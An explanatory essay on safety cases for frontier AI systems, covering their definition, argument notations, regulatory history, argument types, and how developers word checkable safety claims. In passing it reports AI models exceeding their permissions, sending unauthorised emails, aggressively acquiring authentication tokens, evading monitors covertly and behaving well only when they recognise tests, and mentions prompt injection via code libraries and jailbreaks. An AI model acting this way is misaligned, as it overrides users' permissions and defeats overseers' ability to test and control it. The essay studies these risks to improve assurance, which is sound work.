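# Safety Cases for AI Systems: Recording Which Safety Properties Are Promised, on What Evidence and by When

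## What a safety case is and how AI developers came to use it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades, often because a regulator would not let them operate without one. Since 2024, governments and AI developers have taken up the idea for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models about as capable as the most advanced in existence. Typically the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, somebody else reviews it, and then a board or a regulator decides. Because the developer has to spell out what it claims and why, the case also serves as a record that readers can check later to see which safety property the developer promised, for which system, and on what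 grounds.

### The definition and its four parts

Most writers start from the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* reproduces from a defence standard. It defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". Because the case must be comprehensible, a sound argument that no reviewer can follow does not meet the definition. The definition also rules out claims that a system is safe regardless of how or where it is used.

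*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) draws four components from this definition: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In one example from Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. An objective can also be comparative, as when developers of self-driving cars try to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, which is a common aim. An objective has to concern an outcome rather than a process, because a developer could truthfully say "We tested the system with the best available methods" about a dangerous system. Nobody can observe a rate as low as one in ten million per year in a system that is a few months old, so the safety case relies heavily on the developer's argument from tests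 of other things.

The argument explains why the evidence is enough to believe that the system meets the objectives. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who reviewed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, compared a safety case to a court case, except that the activity is not presumed innocent.

Evidence can be test results, mathematical models, expert judgement or records of procedures that people actually follow. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly's point that an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. The second fault seems easier to fall into. The Authority concedes that safety cases in its own field have all too often been collections of documents with no argument connecting them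 to the claim.

A safety case's scope specifies the system version, users, tools, setting and period for which its claim holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a trillion-parameter model that is open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a staff member. The sketch allows for a year of improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once improvements use up this allowance, the developer must write a new case.

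Scope is also the part of the method that fits frontier AI least well. The Military Aviation Authority warns in its manual that claiming safety for every use in every environment is unrealistic, yet developers release frontier models to the public for more or less open-ended use. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that developers of more capable systems may have to argue that particular applications are safe, rather than general release, unless risk assessment improves enough to support a broader claim.

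### How to draw the argument

Safety engineers often set the argument out as a diagram to show reviewers which statements support which. One common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which the consultancy Adelard developed. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that somebody can assess as true or false. An argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to its support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. The six boxes below adapt an example from the military aviation manual.

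| Box | Kind | Content | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | The aircrew are competent to carry out their tasks. | – |
| 2 | Argument | Competent aircrew have qualified for their tasks and have kept in practice. | Box 1 |
| 3 | Claim | The aircrew are qualified. | Box 1, by way of box 2 |
| 4 | Claim | The aircrew are in current practice. | Box 1, by way of box 2 |
| 5 | Evidence | Course reports and training records | Box 3 |
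| 6 | Evidence | Flying logbooks, with proof that supervisors check them every month | Box 4 |

A reviewer can challenge this argument in two places. First, the evidence may not support the claim above it. A logbook that nobody checks is poor evidence, which is why box 6 includes the monthly checks. Second, the lower claims may all be true without establishing the top one. The manual's version has a third branch that the table omits, which is that examiners periodically assess the aircrew. Without it, a pilot who passed the course years ago and flies often satisfies every box in the table, even after picking up dangerous habits.

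Goal Structuring Notation, which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, can express the same content with different shapes. Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the three claims become "goals" in rectangles, Box 2 becomes a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and the two pieces of evidence become "solutions" in circles. Each circle holds a reference to the evidence, which is stored elsewhere. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim down to what supports it, and the standard forbids loops so that no claim can support itself.

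The notation also has shapes for context (which tasks, which aircraft) and for assumptions, statements the author deliberately leaves unproven. The assumption shapes help a sceptical reader by marking where the author offers no further support. A hollow diamond marks a line of argument the author has yet to develop.

The word "argument" causes confusion for readers who move between the two notations. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence it means a single link, such as box 2, whereas users of Goal Structuring Notation, including Buhl and colleagues, use it to mean the whole hierarchy of claims.

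Writing an argument in either notation does not make it true, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions about its own notation. The Military Aviation Authority drew its worked example in PowerPoint and puts more emphasis on who builds the argument. It considers an argument built by one software expert alone weaker than one built by a team that includes the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

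### From prescribed rules to goals

Safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The UK nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 set up a licensing regime that required them, and according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), licences under the Act still require the holder to produce an adequate safety case and review it periodically.

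Elsewhere in British industry, safety law before 1974 consisted mostly of specific rules that legislators wrote after accidents, industry by industry, requiring particular precautions against known dangers. These rules could not keep up with the technology. A committee under Lord Robens, appointed in 1970, reviewed the whole approach, and the Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. The Act set goals and left operators to work out how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, but operators needed a way to show that they had met the goals, and safety cases spread through the high-risk industries.

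The Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people, led to a legal requirement for safety cases offshore. According to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), the first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that the operator of each installation must submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Cullen saw the safety case as a way for the operator to demonstrate safety to itself as well as to the regulator, and as part of a continuing dialogue between them. Rail, defence, healthcare and, more recently, high-rise housing have since adopted versions of the method.

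Goal-based regulation shifts the work of deciding what safety requires from the regulator to the operator. Under a prescriptive rule, an inspector checks that the operator has fitted the required valve, whereas under a goal the operator chooses its own valves and has to explain why the plant is safe enough with them. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches. Rules are public, easy to check and fairly consistent in their effect, but they go out of date and depend on the regulator knowing which precautions work. Safety cases leave that question to the people who know the system best, but a reviewer may accept a poor case, and outsiders may never see it.

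For frontier AI, they favor safety cases, at least for the riskiest systems, because experts have little confidence about which precautions would be sufficient, developers know far more than regulators do, and only a handful of companies would bear the expense. They would still let regulators write firm rules where the risks are well understood, and add more as good practice settles. This position seems reasonable, but it depends on regulators having enough skilled reviewers, which Buhl and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

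### Four arguments that an AI system is safe

An engineer writing a safety case for a reactor starts from a specification of what the reactor was designed to do. AI developers mostly have no such starting point, because training produces a system's capabilities and the developer discovers them afterwards. Lee and colleagues treat this as a central reason why the classical approach does not fully transfer to AI. Researchers therefore had to ask early on what kind of argument could support the top-level claim, the one the entire safety case exists to establish.

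The most influential answer came from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues in *Safety Cases* (March 2024). Their top-level claim is that the probability of a catastrophe during a defined period of deployment stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%. They sorted the arguments that could support this claim into four kinds, which they illustrated with an analogy about a robber and a diamond.

- **Inability.** The system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer removed every restriction. The robber is an infant. To support such a claim, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone might do the harm and designs safe stand-in tasks, and the developer shows that the system fails those tasks even after training on them.
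- **Control.** The system might be capable of the harm if left unrestricted, but measures such as monitoring and isolation would prevent it. The robber is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause the harm and will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. The robber does not steal. This kind of argument rests on an alignment claim, a claim that a system able to cause the harm will not try to.
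- **Deference.** AI advisors at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe. The head of the security company says the diamond is secure.

The four kinds of argument are not fully independent. An evaluator can defer to an AI advisor only after somebody has shown that the advisor is trustworthy, so a deference argument includes a trustworthiness argument about the advisor rather than about the system being evaluated.

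Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down the list as their systems grew more powerful, and their ratings of individual arguments show why. They scored sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would hold up for very powerful systems. Tests for dangerous capabilities, the core of an inability argument, did well on the first two measures but badly on the third, because a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of those capabilities. None of the sixteen got full marks on all three. Inability arguments, the easiest for developers to make, therefore weaken as AI advances, and the arguments meant to replace them still needed research.

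### Adoption by governments and developers

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that they expected the first AI safety cases to be inability arguments, partly because developers were arguably already making such arguments without labelling them. They urged developers to start writing safety cases immediately because they thought the methods would improve only through use, but they warned decision-makers not to rely on the early ones.

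The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Its researchers then built directly on Clymer's categories, producing a sketch of a control case and a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies, and OpenAI followed in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus*, two international surveys of the field, took their definitions from Clymer's and Buhl's papers. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without following the method as closely.

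### What a safety case is not

Developers publish several other documents about the safety of their models that can easily be mistaken for safety cases. Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's computer, and promises that the agent will stay within the permissions the user gave it. In a safety case, the company would have to argue something like "The agent exceeds its permissions rarely enough for this use, and these tests justify believing so."

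In a system card, a developer reports a model's test results, limits and safeguards. An entry for the coding agent might read, "In 1,000 test tasks the agent exceeded its permissions three times." The figure is evidence, but readers must judge for themselves whether three is few enough and whether the test tasks resemble real ones. In practice, system cards overlap a little with safety cases. Buhl and colleagues remark that system cards arguably contain inability arguments already, since a developer who reports low scores on dangerous tasks and then releases the model is inviting readers to conclude that it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm.

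A safety framework is a company-wide policy on how the developer will assess and reduce risk across all its frontier systems. For example, a developer might commit not to release an agent that can disable its own monitoring until it has added further safeguards. Sixteen companies had committed to publishing a framework before the AI Action Summit of 2025. A developer can use its safety case to show that a particular system complies with the framework, but it must also use the case to justify the framework, by explaining why a system that stays under the framework's thresholds is safe enough to release.

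A behaviour specification describes how the developer intends a model to act, for instance, "The agent should ask the user before it touches any file outside the project folder." A developer can write that sentence before training begins, and it remains a correct statement of intent even if the finished agent regularly violates it.

A risk case is an argument that the system is unsafe, for example because an attacker can hide instructions in a code library and the agent will exceed its permissions to follow them. The idea goes back to Haddon-Cave, who wanted risk cases to replace safety cases so that reviewers would concentrate on what could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose instead that outside experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the authorities who considered risk cases, including the Ministry of Defence, rejected them, and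 that the proposal for AI gives little detail. The second objection is fair, but the first may be weaker than it seems, because Haddon-Cave proposed replacing the safety case. A regulator could sensibly reject that and still want a risk case in addition to the safety case.

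## The claim: stating exactly which safety property is promised

To make the top-level claim of its safety case checkable, the company that sells the coding agent has to specify the system, the property, the setting, the threshold and the period. If the claim were only "The coding agent is safe", no reviewer could prove it wrong. After the agent deleted a customer's files, for example, the company could reply that it had meant safe for ordinary use, or safer than other agents, or safe on the day of release.

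### The parts of a complete claim

A language model only produces text and can delete a file only after somebody connects it to a tool that runs commands, so a claim about the coding agent has to cover the model together with its tools, its memory of earlier sessions and the safeguards around it. Lee and colleagues argue that prompts, tools and users' workflows shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety properties apart from the surrounding system. If the claim names only the model, the company can test the model in a locked-down environment and quote the result for an agent with internet access. The claim also needs a version number, because many companies build on a model that another company may update without notice, so the same product name can refer to different systems in March and in June.

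A safety property is something the system always does, never does, or does no more often than a stated rate. When a developer leaves the property vague, whatever they happened to measure tends to take its place. A company that calls its agent "secure" might report how often the agent refuses to write malware, but a customer couldn't learn from that rate whether the agent will read their email. Technical terms can be ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues point out that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's.

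Developers can easily get the setting wrong without noticing, because tests are usually shorter and tidier than real work. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes research published in November 2026 in which Anthropic warns that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model might handle the first request well, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. If the claim about the coding agent doesn't state the setting, the company can test the agent on five-minute jobs and sell it for eight-hour ones.

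Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claim a system is no worse than some baseline without giving a numerical threshold or explaining whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. A numerical threshold can still be unclear. In one of Lee and colleagues' illustrations, an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the approved threshold of 0.25, but a reader can't tell which event, happening how often, would raise the score to 0.25. It also matters which limit the threshold marks. Buhl and colleagues describe a practice from other industries of setting two limits. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, risks below the lower limit need no further work, and for risks in between, the operator must take every reasonably practicable precaution.

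Finally, a probability of harm means little unless the claim states the period it covers. A steady 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm per year adds up to roughly 1 in 100 over ten years, about ten times the risk of a 1 in 1,000 chance over the whole decade. An end date also protects the developer, who would otherwise appear to vouch for the agent even after attackers have had years to study it.

### What the model can do, what it does, and what the system lets happen

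Three claims about the coding agent sound alike but need different evidence. The capability claim is "The model cannot find a way around the permission checker", a separate program that blocks forbidden actions. The behaviour claim is "The model does not try to exceed its permissions", and the claim about the whole system is "No action outside the user's permissions takes effect."

Suppose the model tries to open a forbidden folder and the checker stops it. This makes the behaviour claim false, but the system and capability claims are still true. The capability claim would become false if a tester got the model to bypass the checker even once. A company that reports only the system claim could therefore be relying on a checker that blocks a thousand attempts a day, and its customers would not know.

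OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, includes examples of all three kinds of claim. Each could support the safety of a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what its developer intended. The capability claim is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. The behaviour claim is that the model consistently follows instructions, even vague ones, and that those instructions rule out the routes to severe harm. This claim would be false if the model disobeyed or if the instructions left a route open. The claim about the whole system is that its design and restricted permissions deny the model the access it would need to do harm. A password left by mistake in a configuration file could make that claim false.

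The whole system also changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protections against misuse and misalignment at scale after external release. The same model is part of a different system at each stage, so a claim that holds in the sandbox needs new support before release.

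Developers also publish claims that a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, states that its Astra model can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Stating those conditions is good practice, because the model could not do this alone. But the conditions also make the claim hard to refute, since a failed attempt can always be blamed on the wrong tools. Only sustained failure by skilled testers with good equipment would be strong evidence against it. By contrast, a single success refutes a claim that a model lacks an ability.

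### Absolute, comparative and bounded claims

Lee and colleagues sort the claims in AI safety cases into three families. Assertion-based claims state that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another system. Constrained claims hold only under stated conditions. Capability-limited claims rest on something the system cannot do, either because of outside controls or because of the model itself. The families overlap by design, so a claim may belong to two of them. The wordings below apply their types to the coding agent.

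| Kind of claim | Wording for the coding agent | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The agent is acceptably safe for editing code in approved company projects. | Nothing definite, until the company defines "acceptably safe" |
| Marginal (comparative) | The agent exceeds its permissions no more often than the previous version. | A higher rate than the previous version on the same tasks |
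| Constrained | The agent stays within its permissions when employees use it on internal code without internet access. | A breach under those conditions |
| Envelope-constrained | The agent stays within its permissions for the first two hours of a session, then stops and hands over to the user. | A breach in the first two hours, or a session that runs on |
| Capability-limited by outside controls | The agent can run only the tools on an approved list. | The agent runs any other tool |
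| Capability-limited by the model itself | The agent cannot start a task without an instruction from the user. | The agent starts a task unprompted |

Lee and colleagues treat an absolute claim as a placeholder for more specific claims underneath it, which seems right. An absolute claim at the top of a diagram does no harm as long as somebody fills in those specific claims.

Their last category is less convincing, because it includes models trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to exceed its permissions can usually still exceed them. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that users had found such refusals easy to get around with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's training. Classing a refusal as a capability claim may lead readers to think the model is unable to do what it refuses to do, so it is safer to call it a behaviour claim.

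Comparative claims are attractive when nobody can measure absolute safety, but they can allow risk to grow if each version is compared only with the last. Suppose reviewers accept each new version of the agent as "no worse" if its breach rate is within 10 percent of the previous version's. After eight releases the rate could have more than doubled, even though every release passed review. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI, for example, measures a model's help to would-be makers of biological weapons against the tools available in 2021.

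A claim of "no added risk" instead compares the world with the system to the world without it. The coding agent's maker might argue that releasing the agent does not increase the danger from malware because a rival's agent already writes malware for anyone who asks. To refute this, a critic would have to find attackers who succeeded with the maker's agent and would have failed with the rival's, which is much harder than finding attackers who used the maker's agent.

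OpenAI's framework allows an argument of this type. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the other developer. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than those of the least careful company, but they could still weaken as that company's weaken. A series of "no added risk" claims could all be true while the total risk grew, because each developer would be comparing itself with a world that the others had already made more dangerous.

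Constrained claims are the easiest to support, but they cover less of the system's use. If a claim holds only without internet access and half of the customers switch internet access on, it does not cover those customers. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case may have to explain how the developer will prevent use outside the scope. An envelope-constrained claim includes part of this prevention, because it requires the system to detect when it has left its limits and stop.

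### Aspirations and promises about conduct

Some statements read like claims about a system but cannot be true or false of it. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". This describes a goal of OpenAI's, so no test of any model could contradict it.

The same applies to behaviour specifications. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

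A developer can break a promise about its own conduct, and the evidence for whether it did so is about the company. For example, OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to publish the scope of its testing and its capability results for major deployments. An outsider can check whether OpenAI kept this promise by looking for the publication.

Some sentences combine a promise about what the developer will do with a claim about the system. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability, the lower of its two danger levels, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. Each time it releases such a model, OpenAI implicitly claims that the safeguards meet this standard. Nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise without knowing how much minimizing is sufficient.

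### What published wordings commit a developer to

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind leaves the term undefined in a safety case that a later section examines. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so in practice whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on judgment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, assesses them, taking into account the risk that other companies' models already pose, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

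*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls the standard for High capability "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would suffice. This criticism of the top-level wording is fair. Even thousands of deaths traced to a model would not strictly refute the claim, since small risks do sometimes materialise, although few people would still believe it. Lower down, OpenAI makes a more checkable commitment to set an efficacy threshold for every safeguard. If a monitor had to catch 99 percent of attacks and testers found that it caught 90 percent, the supporting claim would be false. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,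 2026).

Anthropic prefers to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. They specify the system (Anthropic's models deployed as of summer 2025) and the kind of harm with some care, but the threshold is vague. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and both would expect a year without a catastrophe. A catastrophe traced to one of the models would be strong evidence against a risk of 1 in a million, but weaker evidence against 1 in 100.

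Verbal risk ratings are more informative when they change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's second Risk Report, notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings moved from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thereby admitted publicly that it thought the risk had risen, but the two ratings don't show whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

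Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the misalignment assessment into eight main claims, some of which are easier to test than the overall rating. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a covered model repeatedly did complicated forbidden work in an experiment without its monitors noticing, that would directly undermine the claim. Another, "Threat modeling is sufficient", would be refuted by a serious route to harm that Anthropic had not considered. A third is that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This wording is candid, since it is weaker than the "likely" that Anthropic uses for known misalignment. But no single incident could refute the claim, because "somewhat likely" allows for many failures.

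Anthropic also claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Two of its four lines of support make such misalignment "unlikely", and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can support a strong conclusion if they are reasonably independent, but they support it much less if one problem could undermine them all, such as a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Finding this kind of misalignment in one of the covered models would not logically disprove "very unlikely", but it would be a strong reason to distrust the reasoning behind that claim.

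In the full text of its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) adds that it is "moderately confident" that its model Opus 4 does not have consistent, coherent dangerous goals. This sentence makes one claim about the model and another about Anthropic's confidence. Evidence that Opus 4 pursued the same harmful aim across many unrelated tasks would refute the claim about the model. The claim about confidence is harder to check, because a reader would need a long series of such statements to see how often Anthropic is right when it is moderately confident.

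A claim can also lack support without being false. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report that the risk from models automating research and development was very low, and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The risk may still be very low, but readers have less reason to believe it is.

None of these wordings establishes whether a model may send an email without asking. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic rated the overall risk from a later model, Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible" and disclosed in the same document that the model had, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. The two statements are consistent because an unauthorised email is far less serious than a catastrophe. A customer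 who read "very low risk" as a promise about permissions would have misunderstood which property Anthropic had rated.

### From a yearly threshold to a rate per use

Developers that do give a number usually have to translate it before anyone can test it. Suppose a developer claims that its system has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm in a year, during which customers will use it 10 million times. Assume that every use carries the same risk *p* and that the outcome of one use has no bearing on any other. The chance of getting through the year without severe harm is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10 million times, so the claim requires that

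1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000,000 ≤ 1/1,000.

For risks this small, the left-hand side is almost exactly 10,000,000 × *p*. Dividing 1/1,000 by 10 million gives a limit of about 1 in 10 billion per use. Buhl and colleagues use a stricter threshold as an example, 1 in 10 million per year, which would make the limit 1 in 100 trillion per use.

The permitted risk per use depends on how much people use the system. If traffic doubles, the permitted risk halves, even though the model has not changed. It also depends on what counts as a use, since a one-line question and a job that runs overnight present very different opportunities for harm.

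Dividing the yearly limit by the number of uses gives a limit per use that is sufficient but not necessary. If the average risk per use really is 1 in 10 billion, including the risk from flaws that nobody has found yet, the yearly chance of severe harm cannot exceed 1 in 1,000, however the uses are related. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their individual chances. A developer can go wrong by estimating the average from ordinary tests, or by assuming that a system within the yearly limit must also be within the limit per use. Lee and colleagues warn that statistical arguments are sensitive to assumptions of independence and of stationarity, meaning that the risk stays the same over time. With AI systems, all of these assumptions are doubtful.

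Risk is rarely equal across uses. Suppose 9,999,000 of the uses are harmless, and each of the other 1,000 comes from an attacker and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing severe harm. The yearly chance of severe harm is then about 1 in 100, ten times the limit. A tester who sampled ordinary use would almost never encounter an attacker and would report no problem.

Uses are also not independent, because every copy of a model has the same learned parameters and therefore the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the model has a hidden flaw that makes one use in a million cause severe harm, and that without the flaw no use does. If the flaw exists, the 10 million uses will produce about ten severe harms, and at least one is practically certain. The yearly chance of any severe harm is therefore about 1 in 2,000, well within the yearly limit. But the average risk per use is 1 in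 2 billion, five times the converted per-use limit. The two results differ because the harms would occur together or not at all. A developer should therefore state whether its threshold limits the chance of any severe harm or the expected number of them.

Risk also changes during the year. If someone publishes a working attack in the third month, the rate measured in pre-release tests will no longer apply.

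### The coding agent's claim

The company can now replace "The coding agent is safe" with a claim a reviewer could test. The table shows the first two fields of the company's record, the property and the scope, and later sections add the rest. The layout is an illustration, not a published standard, and the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The agent completes an action that its user has not permitted in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks. |
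| Property: meaning of "permitted" | The user allowed the action in the settings or in a reply during the task. Text in files or on web pages cannot grant permission, and neither can a password or access token that the agent finds. |
| Property: meaning of "action" | Reading, changing, deleting or sending data, or running a program. The company counts blocked attempts separately. |
| Property: meaning of "task" | Everything from the user's request to the agent's final reply |
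| Scope: system | Version 4.1, consisting of the model, file editor, command line, web browser, memory and permission checker |
| Scope: users and setting | Professional developers working on their own projects with the default settings, including projects that use code written by strangers |
| Scope: exclusions | Work on live servers, and any use with the permission checker switched off |
| Scope: changes | The claim covers cosmetic changes to the interface. It does not cover a new model, a new tool or a change to the permission checker. |
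| Scope: period | Six months from release |

The definition of "permitted" matters most. NDTV also quotes Anthropic as observing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" when its staff tried out Opus 4.6. A computer will accept such a token from whoever presents it. If the company defined permission as whatever the computer allows, an agent that found and used a colleague's token would never be in breach. Permission has to mean what the user actually decided to allow, even though that is harder to check automatically.

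Counting only completed actions makes this a claim about the whole system. If the company had instead made a claim about the model's behaviour, every blocked attempt would be a breach. The choice is defensible because customers probably care most about what happens to their files. The separate count of attempts should still be recorded, because it shows how heavily the claim relies on the checker.

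The threshold is looser than 1 in 10 billion because most breaches would fall far short of severe harm. The company should still state how many breaches it allows, which is up to 50 over the claim's six months if customers give the agent 10 million tasks a year. A customer with valuable data might well find that too many and want a second, stricter threshold for breaches that expose passwords or destroy work.

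Test results could now show the claim to be false. Suppose testers ran 1,000 tasks that resembled real use and found three breaches, as in the previous section's imagined system card entry. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 and the tasks were independent, fewer than one in a million such test runs would produce three or more breaches, so a reviewer could reject the claim. Finding no breaches in 1,000 tasks would barely support it, because an agent with fifty times the promised breach rate would still pass the test more often than not.

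## Who relies on the claim, and for which decision

Whether a claim is strong enough depends on the decision it informs. A promise that the coding agent exceeds its permissions in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks may be good enough for a hobbyist but far too weak for a hospital. A safety case should therefore name its relying parties, the people and organizations that base a decision on the claim. They differ in how much of the evidence they see and in what they can do if the claim is false.

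### From the approvers to the public

The developer's own approvers decide first whether to release the system, restrict it or send it back for more work. They need the whole case, including the doubts, and are often the only people who see all of it before release. If the claim proves false, they can withdraw the system faster than anyone else. But they also want the product to ship, which is one reason to have a board above them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) gives the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversight of severe risks for EU purposes. OpenAI also presents material changes to the framework to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The framework does not promise that directors will read the safety argument for any particular model.

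A regulator's decisions depend on its legal powers. Britain's nuclear regulator can act before anyone comes to harm, because an operator's licence depends on its safety case. The three American states with frontier AI laws don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Officials there decide whether to investigate or sue, usually after release. They need enough detail to tell an honest mistake from a misleading statement.

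A company that builds a product on someone else's model decides which tools to connect and which controls to add, so it needs to know the conditions under which the supplier's claim holds. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations. He also suggests restricting an AI system's permissions and keeping a way to suspend its autonomous functions. Restricting permissions protects the company even if the supplier's claim is false, whereas a contract mostly helps it recover losses afterwards.

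Users make smaller decisions about individual tasks. A programmer who wants to leave the agent running overnight needs to know whether the claim covers long unattended jobs, but she doesn't need a diagram of the argument. If the agent doesn't behave as claimed, she can revoke its permissions or stop using it.

The public relies on the claim, but other people make the decisions on its behalf. A patient whose records are in a database that the agent helps maintain never chose to rely on the agent and may not know it exists. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), anyone may report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. Employees are better placed to raise an alarm, and the act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a substantial danger from catastrophic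 risk or a breach of the act.

### How a claim passes from a supplier to a builder

A builder can rarely repeat the supplier's tests, so it has to rely on the supplier's claim. Safety engineers handle this with modular safety cases, which divide the argument into parts that different organisations can write. The supplier's module supports a conditional guarantee of the form "If assumptions A, B and C hold, the component has property G." The builder then has to show that A, B and C hold in its own product, and that G, together with its own controls, is enough to support the claim it makes to its customers. If assumption B fails, the component may still have G, but nobody has shown that it does.

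Car makers buy many parts on these terms. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a category, "Safety Element out of Context", for parts that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle they will go into. Suppose the supplier of a steering sensor guarantees that the sensor reports its own faults within 10 milliseconds, and assumes that the car will react within another 50. A car maker whose system takes 200 milliseconds to react cannot use the guarantee as it stands. It has to speed up its system, ask for a different sensor, or show that the slower reaction is still safe.

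In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to supply a component safety case with their models, similar to documents used on the railways and in industrial electronics. It would include the assumptions about how the model will be used, the known ways it fails, and test results tied to an identified configuration. According to them, no frontier developer currently offers its customers such a safety case.

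A team of four also tried to use a real AI safety case as a safety case. For twelve weeks they played the safety experts and decision-makers of an invented company whose robots share a workspace with people. The company wanted a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its product software. It required that the risk of injury be very low and that losses from faulty code stay below $10 million.

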